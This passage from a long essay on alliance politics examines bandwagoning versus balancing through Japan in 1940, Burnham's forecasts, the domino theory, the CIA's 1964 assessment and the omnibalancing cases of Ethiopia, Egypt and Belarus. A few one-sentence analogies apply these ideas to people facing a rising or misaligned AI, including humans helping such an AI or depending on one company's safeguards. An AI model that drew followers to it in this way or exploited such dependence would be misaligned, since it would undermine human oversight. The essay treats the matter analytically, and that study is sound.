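Japan went further than the Lindberghs and joined the likely winner. It had signed a pact against communism with Germany in 1936, so Hitler's agreement with Stalin in August 1939 embarrassed the Japanese who favoured Germany. Japan stayed neutral when war began in Europe. Then Germany defeated the Netherlands and France in six weeks in May and June 1940.

The historian Hosoya Chihiro, whom Schweller quotes, says Germany's new prestige strengthened the Japanese faction that wanted an alliance with it, at the expense of the faction that favoured Britain and the United States. He says the defeats of France and the Netherlands also drew attention to French Indochina and the Dutch East Indies, which now had little protection, and people at every level of Japanese society wanted to seize the chance to expand there. "Don't miss the bus" was the catchphrase of the day. In July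 the army brought down a cabinet that had resisted an alliance. In September its successor signed a pact with Germany and Italy and sent troops into northern Indochina.

The slogan fits both motives, which Schweller thinks reinforced each other, but they are different. To take the colonies, Japan only needed France and the Netherlands to be too weak to defend them, and by July they were. An alliance with Germany made more sense for a government that expected Germany to win the war and decide who owned what afterwards. But the alliance could also help Japan take the colonies, since Japan's leaders counted on it to deter the United States. We therefore can't tell from the alliance alone which motive mattered more.

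Japan's choices in 1941 are better evidence. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June and soon urged Japan to attack from the east. German armies were advancing quickly, so a government that mainly wanted to follow the winner had good reason to agree. Japan instead kept to the neutrality treaty it had signed with the Soviet Union in April, and in July it occupied southern Indochina. Its leaders did plan to attack the Soviet Union if it seemed about to collapse, so belief in a German victory still influenced them. But they chose to expand south, towards the colonies of Southeast Asia and their oil.

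### Burnham's forecasts

James Burnham, an American political theorist, tried to work out the new order in detail in *The Managerial Revolution*, which he wrote in 1940. He argued that capitalism was dying but that socialism would not replace it. He expected power to pass to "managers", meaning executives, technicians, officials and soldiers, and the world to divide into three super-states centred on Germany, Japan and the United States. He thought Germany had moved much further towards rule by managers than Britain or France, and he called its conquest of Europe irreversible.

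George Orwell, in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), set Burnham's forecasts beside what was happening when he made them.

| When Burnham wrote | Events at the time | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany had conquered much of western Europe | Germany would win the war, and would not attack the Soviet Union until it had beaten Britain | Germany attacked in June 1941 with Britain undefeated, and lost the war |
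| Late 1941 | German troops were close to Moscow | The Soviet Union was breaking apart | It held together and drove the Germans out |
| Early 1944 | The Soviet Union and Japan had just made a new treaty | The Soviet Union would help Japan avoid total defeat | It declared war on Japan in August 1945 |
| Winter of 1944–45 | Soviet armies were advancing fast in eastern Europe | The Soviet Union would conquer all of Eurasia | It dominated eastern Europe but never western Europe or most of Asia |

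Orwell argued that Burnham kept predicting that whatever was happening would continue. Within five years, Burnham had predicted first that Germany would dominate Russia and then that Russia would dominate Germany. Orwell blamed this on the worship of power, which he thought was partly cowardice. To people who admire power, he wrote, "Whoever is winning at the moment will always seem to be invincible." He thought they also expect change to be faster and more complete than it is.

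The forecasts in the table fit this pattern well, but two of Burnham's others fit it less well. He expected Germany and the Soviet Union to fight each other eventually, even though they were partners in 1940. He was right that they would fight, but wrong about when the war would start and who would win. He also expected the United States to become the centre of a super-state when its army was still small. That forecast turned out to be largely correct. Orwell quoted it but left it off the list of predictions on which he judged Burnham.

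It is harder to show that admiration caused the mistakes. People often expect a trend to continue even when they dislike where it is going. In the same essay Orwell called capitalism "obviously doomed", and he did not admire the oligarchies he feared would replace it.

Orwell inferred Burnham's admiration mostly from his tone. In "Lenin's Heir", the essay that forecast Soviet conquest, Burnham dwelt on the lavish banquets Stalin held while Soviet citizens starved. He wrote that deliberately starving several million people was an act "attributed ordinarily only to gods". Orwell allowed that this might be partly ironic, but he read the essay as homage. He concluded that Burnham had sympathised with Germany while it was winning and had since transferred that sympathy to the Soviet Union.

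Burnham's later career counts against the second half of that conclusion. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), he urged the United States to lead a worldwide fight against Soviet communism, and he remained a prominent anti-communist for the rest of his working life. He may have greatly overestimated Soviet power, but he wanted to resist it. Similarly, someone who believed an AI was winning might help it, keep out of its way or try harder to stop it.

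### Four reasons to join

In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan said that a certain proportion of communists joined mainly because they believed communism was "the coming thing, the movement of the future". He added that they expected those who joined early to be the ones who survived and perhaps thrived. He didn't say how large the proportion was. Schweller takes the remark from the political scientist Robert Jervis.

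Some people join a rising movement out of fear, because they expect the winner to punish those who stayed away. Others join for advancement, such as a better job or a share of power. A third group enjoys being on the winning side, and Schweller notes that this can happen even when they have no illusions about the winner. All three groups need to believe that the movement will win, or at least that it may. People who join because they think the movement is right do not need that belief and may stay with it when it is losing.

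Orwell thought that what looked like political conviction was often a desire for advancement. Many of the English admirers of the Soviet Union were scientists, teachers, journalists and officials who felt held back by a society that was still partly aristocratic. He argued that they saw the Soviet Union as a system that gave power to people like themselves. As evidence, he pointed out that few of them took an interest in it until its government had become unmistakably totalitarian. But mass unemployment and the rise of Hitler gave people other reasons to admire the Soviet Union at that time.

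The date when someone joined can help separate conviction from other motives. The Nazi Party had about 850,000 members when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. By 1 May, when it stopped admitting most new members, it had about 2.5 million. Those who joined in the 1920s, when the party was small and unsuccessful, probably believed in it, while many who joined in the spring of 1933 were responding to its victory. Many of the newcomers were civil servants and teachers, and a law passed that April let the government dismiss officials whose politics it distrusted. For them, a party card could protect a job or lead to a better one, so the date alone cannot separate fear from ambition.

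Distance from the winner can help with that. Anne Lindbergh lived across an ocean from Germany, which couldn't easily punish her or give her a post, so fear of punishment and ambition don't explain her book very well, though a dread of war might. Orwell similarly remarked that Burnham's open admiration for Nazi methods depended on the Atlantic being wider than the Channel.

The pleasure of backing a winner is the hardest motive to isolate. Schweller calls it the rarest, and his examples have other possible explanations. The southern German states were enthusiastic about Prussia after it defeated France in 1871, but they had fought as its allies and many of their people wanted a united Germany. Many Austrians welcomed union with Germany in 1938, which some of them had wanted for twenty years. Schweller also cites Machiavelli's account of the Italian rulers and cities that offered Louis XII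 of France their friendship after he took Lombardy, but they could easily have done so out of fear of the French army nearby.

Orwell proposed looking for the worship of power in print by counting the hostile references to Nazism in the British left-wing press between 1935 and 1945. He had "little doubt" that they would peak in 1937–38 and 1944–45 and drop off between 1939 and 1942, while Germany seemed to be winning. But he did not do the count, and a drop could have other causes. Communist papers had to adjust to Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939, and the British government banned the main one, the *Daily Worker*, from January 1941 until the autumn of 1942.

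The months after June 1941 would be the best ones to examine. Germany was still advancing, but it had attacked the Soviet Union, so loyal communists had good reason to denounce it again. If left-wing writers stayed mild about Nazism until the German defeats of late 1942, that would support Orwell. If they turned hostile at once, they had been following Moscow rather than whichever side was winning.

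### When the victories stopped

Orwell conceded that the smaller countries of Europe, demoralised by the 1930s, might have accepted German leadership if Germany had kept some of its promises. Instead, German rule quickly made people hate it. He dated this change to about the beginning of 1941, well before Germany began to lose, so it was German treatment that turned people against the occupiers, rather than any doubt that Germany would win. Armed resistance mostly grew later, once it seemed to have a chance. In France, many young men took to the hills in 1943 to avoid forced labour in Germany, and by then an Allied victory looked likely.

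Germany's allies also responded to its defeats. Romania and Bulgaria changed sides in 1944 as the Soviet army reached them. Japan fought on for three months after Germany surrendered. It was defending its own empire and had not depended on Germany for most of its conquests.

Staying loyal to the end is not clear proof of conviction either. A few hundred French volunteers in the Waffen-SS, the military branch of Hitler's SS, helped defend Berlin in the last days of the war. Many were committed fascists, but they also faced trial for treason if they went home. Orwell noted that hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens had gone over to the Germans and took this as a sign of weak loyalty to Stalin. But many of them were prisoners of war who might otherwise have starved in German camps.

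Kennan hoped that communism, too, would lose followers if it suffered defeats. In a lecture of March 1947, collected in *Measures Short of War* (1991), he argued that a resounding setback for the communists in Greece would influence people well beyond that country. He thought modest American help there might "turn a critical tide" in Europe, but warned that money and goods alone would not restore confidence. The book's editors note that communist party membership in Western Europe was then close to its highest ever.

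European communists suffered several setbacks in the late 1940s. They left the governments of France and Italy in May 1947, the Italian party and its allies lost the election of 1948, and the Greek communists lost their civil war in 1949. The French party lost many of its members over the following years, but the Italian party still had more than two million in 1954. Some Italians may have stayed because communism was still advancing elsewhere, above all in China. Others had joined a party that ran their town council, trade union and social club, and it still ran them after losing a national election.

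## Did the dominoes fall in the Cold War?

Kennan hoped that a communist defeat in Greece would discourage communists across Europe. Many American officials feared the reverse, that one communist victory would lead to others. This fear became the domino theory, which holds that when one country falls to a hostile power or movement, its neighbours will soon fall or change sides, followed by more distant countries that relied on the same protector. The theory assumes that most countries will bandwagon rather than balance. It was one of the main reasons the United States fought in Vietnam.

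### From rotten apples to dominoes

In February 1947 Britain told the United States that it could no longer afford to support Turkey or the Greek government, which was fighting communist rebels. President Truman wanted Congress to fund the aid instead and invited its leaders to the White House. According to the Marshall Foundation's *The Truman Doctrine* (2014), Secretary of State George Marshall told them that this was the first of a series of crises that might extend Soviet domination to Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

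Marshall's deputy, Dean Acheson, thought Marshall had put the case badly and made it again more vividly. Acheson recalled comparing the countries at risk to "apples in a barrel infected by one rotten one", in a passage that the historian Edwin Moïse quotes in *The Domino Theory*. He warned that Greece would infect Iran and everything to the east, as well as Africa and Western Europe. Moïse finds the geography peculiar, because Greece's only non-communist neighbour was Turkey, which already bordered the Soviet Union. Congress approved the money by large majorities.

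President Eisenhower introduced the domino metaphor on 7 April 1954, when France was losing its war against the Vietminh, a communist-led independence movement in Indochina. In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1954) said that if you knock over the first in a row of dominoes, it is a "certainty" that the last "will go over very quickly". But he described Burma, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Indonesia following Indochina only as a "possible sequence of events".

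Suppose that each country can fall only after the one before it, and that each fall gives the next country an 80 per cent chance of following. If Indochina fell, Indonesia, four steps later, would have about a 41 per cent chance of falling. If the chance at each step were 50 per cent, Indonesia's would be about 6 per cent. An official could therefore be seriously worried about the first countries in the row and still expect the last to survive.

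Eisenhower's government soon qualified the theory. After the Vietminh defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu in May, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that the theory was based on the assumption that each country would face the threat alone, and that it need not apply if they formed an alliance. This is close to Walt's view that states are more likely to bandwagon when they have no allies.

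China had already provided a larger test of the domino theory. The communists won its civil war in 1949, but no string of countries fell afterwards. Burma's government survived despite a long and almost undefended border with China. Moïse asks why officials then expected the fall of Indochina, which had about 5 per cent of China's population, to have a greater effect. The Chinese revolution did help the Vietminh, who could get Chinese weapons and training across the border from 1950, and the war began to turn in their favour.

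### Four ways a defeat could spread

Officials seldom explained how one defeat would lead to the next. One defeat could cause another in at least four ways. One is military spillover, in which the winner uses new territory to attack the country beyond it. North Vietnam, for example, moved troops and supplies through Laos and Cambodia to fight in South Vietnam. Another is subversion, in which a victorious party arms, trains or shelters rebels elsewhere, as China did for the Vietminh. Both work best across a shared border.

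A defeat can also make other countries lose faith in a protector. If the United States abandoned one ally, others, even thousands of miles away, might doubt its promises and make terms with the enemy, and the enemy might become bolder. *Testing theories of alliance formation* quotes a 1983 speech in which President Reagan warned that if the United States could not defend itself in Central America, "our alliances will crumble".

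Finally, people may imitate a success, either because it shows them that a revolution can work or because they think the winner represents the future. President Kennedy combined this argument with one about military spillover in 1963, when he said that losing South Vietnam would give China a better position for a guerrilla assault on Malaya and give the impression that China and the communists were the wave of the future.

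Moïse concludes that most believers in the domino theory based it on perceptions, especially perceptions of American resolve. They did not argue that Indochina's people and resources would make the communists strong enough to take the rest of Southeast Asia. They seem to have assumed that neither friends nor enemies could understand a policy of defending some places and not others.

### The CIA's doubts

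In 1964 President Johnson, who was reluctant to send large forces to Vietnam, asked whether the domino theory was true. The CIA's Board of National Estimates, which prepared the agency's forecasts, answered on 9 June in *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a "Domino Effect"?* (1964). It judged that if South Vietnam and Laos fell, probably no other country in the region would quickly become communist, with the possible exception of Cambodia. Any further spread would take time, and events could turn against the communists in the meantime.

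The analysts thought that a defeat would affect every country in the region directly and at the same time, rather than as "a shock wave passing from one nation to the next". How far each country moved towards the communists would depend partly on what the United States did next. On this view, Thailand would be responding to doubts about American protection, so it could move before Cambodia fell.

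The memorandum still predicted profound damage to the American position, especially because the United States had publicly promised to save South Vietnam and Laos. The loss of faith would therefore be partly America's own doing, since each speech that called South Vietnam vital gave other allies more reason to worry if it fell. *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, a government policy paper from the same year, noted this effect and called the conflict a "test case" of American capacity.

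Johnson's most senior advisers rejected the analysts' view. Moïse reports that the secretaries of state and defence, the director of the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all endorsed the domino theory. The chiefs said that Thailand would fall "almost automatically". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, later decided that the theory was wrong, but confirmed that he had believed it at the time. In a poll of February 1965, 78 per cent of Americans thought the communists would take all of Southeast Asia if the United States withdrew, and 10 per cent disagreed.

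### Southeast Asia after 1975

The United States withdrew its troops from Vietnam in 1973. In April 1975 the communist Khmer Rouge captured Cambodia's capital, and about two weeks later North Vietnamese forces took Saigon. Communists completed their takeover of Laos in December.

Only three countries fell, and South Vietnam was not the first. Moïse writes that the Vietnamese communists could have won in Laos much earlier but held back because a victory there might have complicated the struggle for South Vietnam. The three countries had also been part of one connected war for years. Military spillover and subversion explain their fall better than a sudden loss of faith in America.

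Outside Indochina, the analysts' forecasts held up well.

| Country | Forecast in 1964 if South Vietnam and Laos fell | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | A move towards neutrality and less cooperation with the United States | Opened relations with China in 1975, and American combat forces left by 1976, but the communists never took power |
| Philippines | Some pressure to restrict American bases, but no change of policy | Opened relations with China in 1975 and kept the bases until the early 1990s |
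| Taiwan | Dismay, but no deal with the communists | Made no deal |
| Japan | More neutralist feeling, but no major change of policy | Remained an American ally |
| China | More confidence and more prestige among revolutionaries | Went to war with communist Vietnam in 1979 |

The match is an imperfect test because the memorandum was about a defeat in the mid-1960s, which might have done more harm than the later one. It is also unclear whether Vietnam's victory caused Thailand and the Philippines to approach China. They may have been following the examples of President Nixon, who visited Beijing in 1972, and Malaysia, which opened relations with China in 1974.

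The communist states then turned on one another. After repeated Khmer Rouge attacks across the border, Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and installed a friendly government. China, which had backed the Khmer Rouge, invaded Vietnam two months later. Thailand and China worked together against Vietnam in the 1980s, and China ended its support for Thailand's communist rebels. Vietnam's success alarmed its neighbours, and they balanced against it, as Walt would expect. Believers in the domino theory missed this possibility partly because they were vague about which communists would take over, as if a Vietnamese, Chinese or Soviet victory would have the same effect.

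### What Soviet leaders learned from American defeats

Fear of falling dominoes was also common outside the Cold War. Jack Snyder, whom Schweller quotes, observed that most empires defending distant commitments had feared dominoes, while most rising challengers had expected others to join them. *Dominoes and Bandwagons* (Jervis and Snyder 1991) collects essays on whether such fears were a rational response, a psychological reaction or a domestic political tactic. In her chapter, Deborah Larson argued that some weak regimes bandwagon to stay in office.

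These explanations can all be partly true. The political scientist Douglas Macdonald argued that the domino theory began under Truman as a rational response to an arguably real threat, then gained momentum and distorted how officials saw the world. Moïse gives domestic politics more weight, arguing that if Eisenhower had called Vietnam only moderately important, many voters would have opposed spending anything on it, and his rivals would have accused him of abetting communist aggression.

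Hopf (1994), in *Peripheral Visions*, tested the fear about American resolve against speeches and articles by Soviet leaders and officials between 1965 and 1990. He covered Soviet gains in Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua, and losses in Ghana, the Middle East and Grenada. He found that Soviet leaders did not infer from American defeats in poor countries that the United States would abandon Western Europe or Japan. He concluded that fighting in such places mainly to deter the Soviet Union had been unnecessary and counterproductive.

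Public statements may not reveal what leaders privately believed. But Soviet propagandists had good reason to claim that American alliances were collapsing, so their failure to do so is fairly strong evidence for Hopf. However, *Testing theories of alliance formation* notes that Soviet officials believed in a broader kind of momentum. They claimed that shifts of power in their favour would make further gains easier, and thought that Soviet strength had forced the United States to accept better relations in the 1970s.

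Soviet intervention in Africa also increased after Saigon fell. Soviet weapons and Cuban troops helped a Marxist movement win power in Angola in 1975–76 and helped Ethiopia defeat a Somali invasion in 1977–78. America's reluctance to fight another war probably made intervening less risky for the Soviet Union. But the opportunities came from local events that began in 1974, the collapse of Portugal's empire and a revolution in Ethiopia.

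America's important allies did not behave as the theory predicted either. No member of NATO left the alliance after 1975. Some governments had never depended on American resolve as much as Washington supposed. In 1949 the Shah of Iran told Truman that his country had "always fought Russia with her bare hands". The Shah was asking for help and had reason to sound determined, but Iran's resistance in 1946 supports his claim.

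### Did the Vietnam War buy time?

Defenders of the theory can say that most dominoes stayed up because the United States held them up. Bet On It's *The Domino Theory Reconsidered* points out that if leaders act on a warning and the disaster does not happen, the warning was not necessarily wrong. The theory predicts what will happen if the protector gives up, and the United States did not give up in Greece, for example.

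The United States did give up in Vietnam, but defenders of the domino theory reply that Vietnam's neighbours had become much stronger by then. Nixon wrote in 1967 that the war had "bought vitally needed time" for them. Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, agreed, and called himself a "believer in the domino theory".

Ngoei (2024), in *The Vietnam War and the Regional Context*, gives reasons to doubt that the war saved other Southeast Asian countries from communism. The Philippine government defeated its communist rebels by 1954 with American help, and by the mid-1950s Britain and its local allies had badly weakened the communist rebels in Malaya. Lee Kuan Yew jailed his left-wing opponents in Singapore in 1963. All this happened before the United States sent combat units to Vietnam in 1965. It is evidence that containment worked, in the sense that outside help strengthened local opponents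 of communism, but not that the war saved the region.

Indonesia is the most important case because it had the third-largest communist party in the world. In October 1965 a group linked to the party killed six generals. The army used this to destroy the party, killing half a million people or more. Some defenders of the Vietnam War say that America's stand there gave the officers the confidence to act. Moïse calls the evidence for this very thin. Ngoei stresses the army's own reasons, including its hostility to the party and its fear that President Sukarno's conflict with Malaysia and Britain would become a full-scale war.

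Lee's testimony is hard to judge. Ngoei found that governments in the region presented themselves as vulnerable dominoes to get more American aid, so they had a reason to sound frightened. Some also gained from the war. Military supply contracts, for example, helped Singapore grow rich. The war may therefore have strengthened a few neighbours, though their worst internal dangers had mostly passed by the late 1960s.

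### Why Eastern Europe was different

The domino theory's best case came in 1989, when the Soviet Union stopped protecting the communist governments of Eastern Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev made it clear that Soviet troops would no longer keep them in power. By the end of the year, communists had lost control of Poland, Hungary, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the leaders of Bulgaria and Romania had also fallen. Stephen Van Evera, whom Schweller quotes, called this "the only widespread domino effect on record".

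Much of this was a simultaneous shock of the kind the CIA's analysts had described in 1964. Most of these governments relied on the same army to protect them from their own people, and they all lost that protection at once. But events in one country also affected the next. When Hungary opened its border with Austria, thousands of East Germans escaped through it, which weakened their government and encouraged the protesters who stayed.

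Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia lost much less in 1975, because they had armies willing to fight communists at home and governments that did not need American troops to stay in office. If people facing a rising AI all relied on one company's safeguards, they would be more like the governments of Eastern Europe, since a single failure could expose them all. With separate defences, they could more easily keep resisting after one failed.

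Whether people join or resist a winner also depends on what they expect from it. Many Eastern Europeans hoped to live as Western Europeans did and had little fear of being conquered by them, so each success made the next attempt more attractive. Vietnam's victory gave its neighbours a reason to resist, because its army of about a million men had just overrun one country and soon invaded another.

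Political change could spread by imitation even to countries the Soviet Union did not protect. Albania had broken with the Soviet Union in 1961 and had no Soviet troops on its soil, yet its communists gave up their monopoly of power in 1990 after mass protests. But the example of popular revolt was not always enough. China's army had crushed the protests in Beijing in June 1989, and the communist governments of China, Vietnam, North Korea and Cuba all survived.

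## When do leaders turn to a dangerous outside power against a rival they fear more?

Rulers outside communist Eastern Europe have also sought a foreign power's protection from their own people, sometimes turning to a power they distrusted or had recently opposed. In 1991 the political scientist Steven David offered a theory of such choices, which he called omnibalancing. He argued that leaders choose allies to counter every threat to their survival in power, including threats from inside their country. They may therefore appease one dangerous enemy to defeat another they fear more.

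### Why a leader may choose differently from his country

Waltz and Walt usually treat a state as a single actor trying to protect itself, while David starts with the leader who makes the decision. He wrote about the Third World, by which he meant nearly every country outside Europe, North America and a few other rich or powerful states. Many of its leaders had taken power illegitimately and could face prison or death if they lost it. He thought they would sometimes sacrifice their country's long-term security to stay in power.

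Third World leaders after 1945 often faced their most dangerous enemies at home. Other states rarely conquered their countries outright, but coups were common. David counted at least 183 successful coups and 174 failed ones between 1945 and mid-1985. Leaders facing such threats would choose the outside power "most likely to do whatever necessary to keep them in power", according to a passage quoted in *Internal Threat Alliances* (Quirk, 2014).

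A leader might turn to a dangerous outside power because that power is arming the leader's enemies. Suppose a government has 100 units of strength, 30 of them supplied by its patron, and faces rebels with 80, half of them supplied by the patron's rival. If the government changes sides, it loses the 30 but gains the rebels' 40, and so leads them by 110 to 40. Even if the old patron then gives its 30 units to the rebels, the government leads by 110 to 70, which is better than the original 100 to 80. A friendly power could also offer the government 40 units, but not by taking them from the rebels.

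The alliance may still harm the country by bringing foreign bases, debts or a war it would otherwise have avoided. A leader who expects the rebels to kill him has good reason to accept that harm.

### Ethiopia changes patrons

Ethiopia was an American ally when army officers overthrew Emperor Haile Selassie in 1974. By early 1977 Mengistu Haile Mariam had become their undisputed leader. He was fighting separatists in Eritrea, and neighbouring Somalia claimed the Ogaden, a region of eastern Ethiopia with a largely Somali population. The Soviet Union had backed both the separatists and Somalia. It had armed Somalia heavily and, as War on the Rocks notes, had a naval and air base there.

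A student essay, *Balance of Power in the Third World* (2007), summarises David's explanation of why Mengistu then sided with the Soviet Union. The United States gave him enough weapons to deal with Somalia but not with Eritrea as well. By switching to the Soviet side, he could get more weapons and deprive both enemies of their main supporter. Remnek's *Soviet Policy in the Horn of Africa* dates the critical Soviet commitments to 1976 and 1977. In April 1977 Mengistu expelled most of the American military mission.

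Somalia invaded Ethiopia in July 1977. The Soviet Union stopped arming Somalia and helped Ethiopia drive the Somalis out by March 1978. Ethiopia's change of patron worked against Somalia, much as David's theory would suggest.

Soviet support worked much less well in Eritrea. The Soviet Union had sent Ethiopia more than $2.3 billion in military aid by 1983, but according to The Strategy Bridge's *To the Last Bullet*, Mengistu could not defeat the rebels in Eritrea or in the province of Tigray. MERIP's *Alignments in the Horn* (1987) describes him quietly rebuilding relations with the West while keeping his Soviet alliance. He fled the country in May 1991, with Soviet support gone and rebels approaching the capital.

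Ideology is another possible explanation, since the officers had declared Ethiopia socialist before they changed patrons. David thought ideology mattered little. He pointed out that Mengistu later retreated from Marxism-Leninism as Soviet support declined, and restored military ties with Israel.

### Egypt turns to Israel's protector

Anwar Sadat inherited a Soviet alliance when he became president of Egypt in 1970. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since 1967, and the United States was Israel's main supporter. Sadat expelled Soviet military advisers in 1972, which Horn Review describes as a turn towards Washington. But he went to war against Israel the following year with a largely Soviet-equipped army. He changed sides more clearly after the war, when he accepted American mediation, ended Egypt's friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1976 and signed a peace treaty with Israel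 in 1979.

Sadat also had enemies at home. In May 1971 he arrested a group of powerful rivals, some of them close to Moscow. In January 1977 cuts in food subsidies set off riots that he needed the army to stop. The United States could give him economic aid and press Israel to return the Sinai. David therefore counted Egypt as a second case of omnibalancing, in which a leader joined a hostile superpower to deal with more pressing dangers.

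Egypt is a weaker test of the theory than Ethiopia, because recovering the Sinai was good for the country as well as for Sadat, and concern for Egypt's security alone might have led to the same policy. Wallsh (2018), in *Switching Sides*, asks why Syria took a different course after fighting in the same war. Like Egypt, Syria had lost land to Israel and relied on Soviet weapons. Its president, Hafez al-Assad, belonged to a religious minority and may have found peace with Israel harder to survive politically. But Israel was more reluctant to give up the Golan Heights, which overlook its northern towns, than the Sinai, so Assad had less to gain from changing sides.

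An alliance that eases one domestic danger can make another worse. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, after his new alignment, and the peace with Israel was one of their grievances.

### What a strong ally can do for a weak government

Deborah Larson's main criticism of Walt was that his theory could not explain why states in similar positions behave differently. Some strong states bandwagon, and some weak ones balance. She proposed measuring a state's strength partly by its institutions and by whether people accept its rulers as legitimate. A regime that lacks both may gain a lot by joining a great power. As Schweller summarises her account, the great power may stop supporting subversion, help undermine the regime's rivals and provide economic aid. The regime may also acquire "an aura of invincibility" from its ally's victories.

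That last benefit depends on what people at home believe. Conspirators may abandon a coup because they expect the ally to intervene, even if it never would. The regime would then have to stay on good terms with its ally, or at least appear to, which gives the ally influence over it.

Schweller answers that Walt and Waltz would already count such regimes as weak states. That works for a country whose government barely functions, but less well for one with an unpopular ruler and a large, capable army, which could still be strong against its neighbours. Larson's account implies that such a state may change its alignment when the ruler's domestic position changes, even if the military balance has not.

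Jack Levy and Michael Barnett emphasised a ruler's need for resources. A ruler who needs more weapons can tax his people or cut their benefits, but either could provoke opposition. An ally can supply the money or weapons instead. Their case was Egypt from 1962 to 1973. After Israel defeated Egypt in 1967, Nasser agreed to withdraw his army from Yemen, where it had been fighting royalists backed by Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya then began paying Egypt a yearly subsidy.

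Walt's finding that aid by itself has little effect on alliances seems to contradict them. Both could be true if aid changes a ruler's alignment mainly when he can't deal with his most urgent danger without it. Nasser needed to rebuild a beaten army, and the war had closed the Suez Canal, one of his main sources of foreign currency. The same payment might not have changed his alignment five years earlier.

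### Bandwagoning, or balancing against a nearer threat?

David accepted that a leader may "bandwagon" with a superpower to balance against enemies that the superpower supports. But he denied that Egypt and Ethiopia had bandwagoned, because neither had appeased its main threat. In his view, Ethiopia's Mengistu appeased the Soviet Union, a secondary enemy, to defeat Somalia and the Eritreans.

Omnibalancing can also be used to defend Walt. If leaders ally against whatever most endangers them, it supports his general argument that threats drive alliances. Schweller quotes David's own statement that omnibalancing shows apparent bandwagoning to be "really consistent with balancing behavior (albeit against internal threats)". The two theories still differ over whose survival matters. Walt's theory is about the survival of the state, so it cannot easily explain a leader who saves himself at his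 country's expense.

How to classify Ethiopia depends on which enemy was its main one. *Balance of Power in the Third World* raises the possibility that it was the Soviet Union, because Somalia and the Eritrean rebels might not have been serious threats without Soviet help. Mengistu would then have been bandwagoning in Walt's sense. The Eritrean rebels' later record counts against this, because they fought on for more than a decade against an army that the Soviet Union was now supplying, and they won. Somalia's army depended much more on Soviet weapons, but its government invaded Ethiopia against Soviet wishes.

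The essay also objects that the Eritreans and Somalis wanted territory and did not care who governed Ethiopia. That is true of their aims, but Mengistu could still have lost his position if they had defeated him. Many specialists David cites thought he could not survive without a satisfactory settlement in Eritrea.

Almost any alliance helps a ruler against somebody, so testing David's theory requires ranking the ruler's enemies by how much he fears them before he changes sides. The location of his most loyal troops is one useful sign. If they guard the palace while ordinary units hold the border, he probably fears a coup more than an invasion.

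The stronger power benefits in much the same way whether its new ally is balancing or bandwagoning. The Soviet Union gained a large ally on the Red Sea whatever Mengistu's motive was. A government that feared a rival state more than a misaligned AI could likewise strengthen the AI while believing that it was balancing.

### Do domestic threats predict alliances?

Nakamura (2011), in *Who Protects Me from Whom?*, tested David's theory on leaders of developing countries between 1945 and 2001. The main test used about 5,000 observations, each covering one leader in one year, to estimate what affected the odds of a new alliance. External threats had no statistically significant effect. Each additional point on the scale of revolutionary threats raised the odds by about 24 per cent, while each point on the scale of political threats lowered them by about 32 per cent.

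The first two results fit David's theory, but the third does not. Nakamura suggests that leaders let unrest grow until it is serious enough to attract military aid. The categories are also unclear, since the article treats coups as a revolutionary threat in one passage and a political threat in another. More importantly, the test counts alliances with any state, so it can show that frightened leaders look for allies, but not that they turn to powers they also fear.

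Leaders with a defence pact were about 20 per cent less likely to lose office in a given year. Alliances with China or the Soviet Union (later Russia) were associated with a lower risk, and alliances with the United States with a higher one. Allies may have protected these leaders, but governments may also prefer to ally with leaders who look likely to stay in power.

Carter's 2022 study comes closer to David's claim because it looks at weak states that allied with aggressors. Carter found that these states allied with aggressive neighbours when they faced an external threat, and especially during domestic strife. He recommends that states defending the existing order identify unstable weak states early and help them build effective governments.

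The question is difficult to test because recorded cases of bandwagoning are rare. *If You See a Bandwagon, Is It Really Too Late?* (Carter 2015), an earlier version of this research, used a statistical model and standard data on alliances, military disputes and political regimes to estimate what made a state balance, bandwagon or do neither. Only 31 of its 83,107 observations of pairs of states were cases of bandwagoning, or about one in 2,700. They included Iraq and Sudan in the 1960s and, more surprisingly, Indonesia and Australia.

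In that version, states were more likely to bandwagon with more hostile aggressors, but domestic stability had no clear effect. The estimate was so imprecise that stability might have made bandwagoning less than half as likely or more than six times as likely. The measure of stability was also poor for David's purposes, because it counted a country as unstable merely for being in a military dispute with another state. The published finding about domestic strife may rest on better data, but it is less secure than the finding about external threats, which appears in both versions.

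### Seven neighbours of China and Russia

Motin explains similar choices without appealing to domestic politics. His book finds that bandwagoning with China or Russia has been rare in contemporary Asia and Europe. The only states that did so were in conflict with a third state and received little American help. He examines Armenia, Belarus, Serbia, Cambodia, Myanmar, North Korea and Pakistan.

He distinguishes full alignment from two weaker forms of accommodation, one for survival and one for profit. A state's choice depends on how severe the threat from China or Russia is, how intense its conflict with the third rival is, and how much American help it gets. E-International Relations' *Review* (2024) praises him for admitting that North Korea does not fit his theory, but argues that his study, which begins in 2008, starts too late to explain that case.

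Motin's detailed cases are all states that bandwagoned, so they cannot show how often states in the same position refused. Several are also hard to classify as bandwagoning or balancing. Pakistan's closeness to China is directed mainly against India, so Walt would probably call it balancing. Armenia relied on Russia against Azerbaijan, which took the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 while Russian peacekeepers stood by. Armenia still feared Azerbaijan but no longer believed that Russia would help, and it soon froze its participation in the Russian-led alliance.

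Motin partly blames American pressure over democracy and human rights for driving states such as Belarus and Myanmar towards Russia and China. He argues that if Washington stopped trying to change their governments, these states would probably move away from their powerful neighbours and start to balance against them.

Belarus suggests that domestic threats deserve a larger place in his theory. Its president, Alexander Lukashenko, had long resisted closer union with Russia, and in July 2020 he arrested 33 Russian mercenaries and accused them of plotting unrest. In August huge crowds protested against his claim to have won re-election. Within weeks he asked Vladimir Putin for help, and Putin offered a police force in reserve and a loan of $1.5 billion. Russia's military strength and the level of American assistance had changed little in that time. In February 2022 Lukashenko let Russian troops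 invade Ukraine from Belarusian territory.

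## Who enters a war when the winner seems clear, and does it pay?

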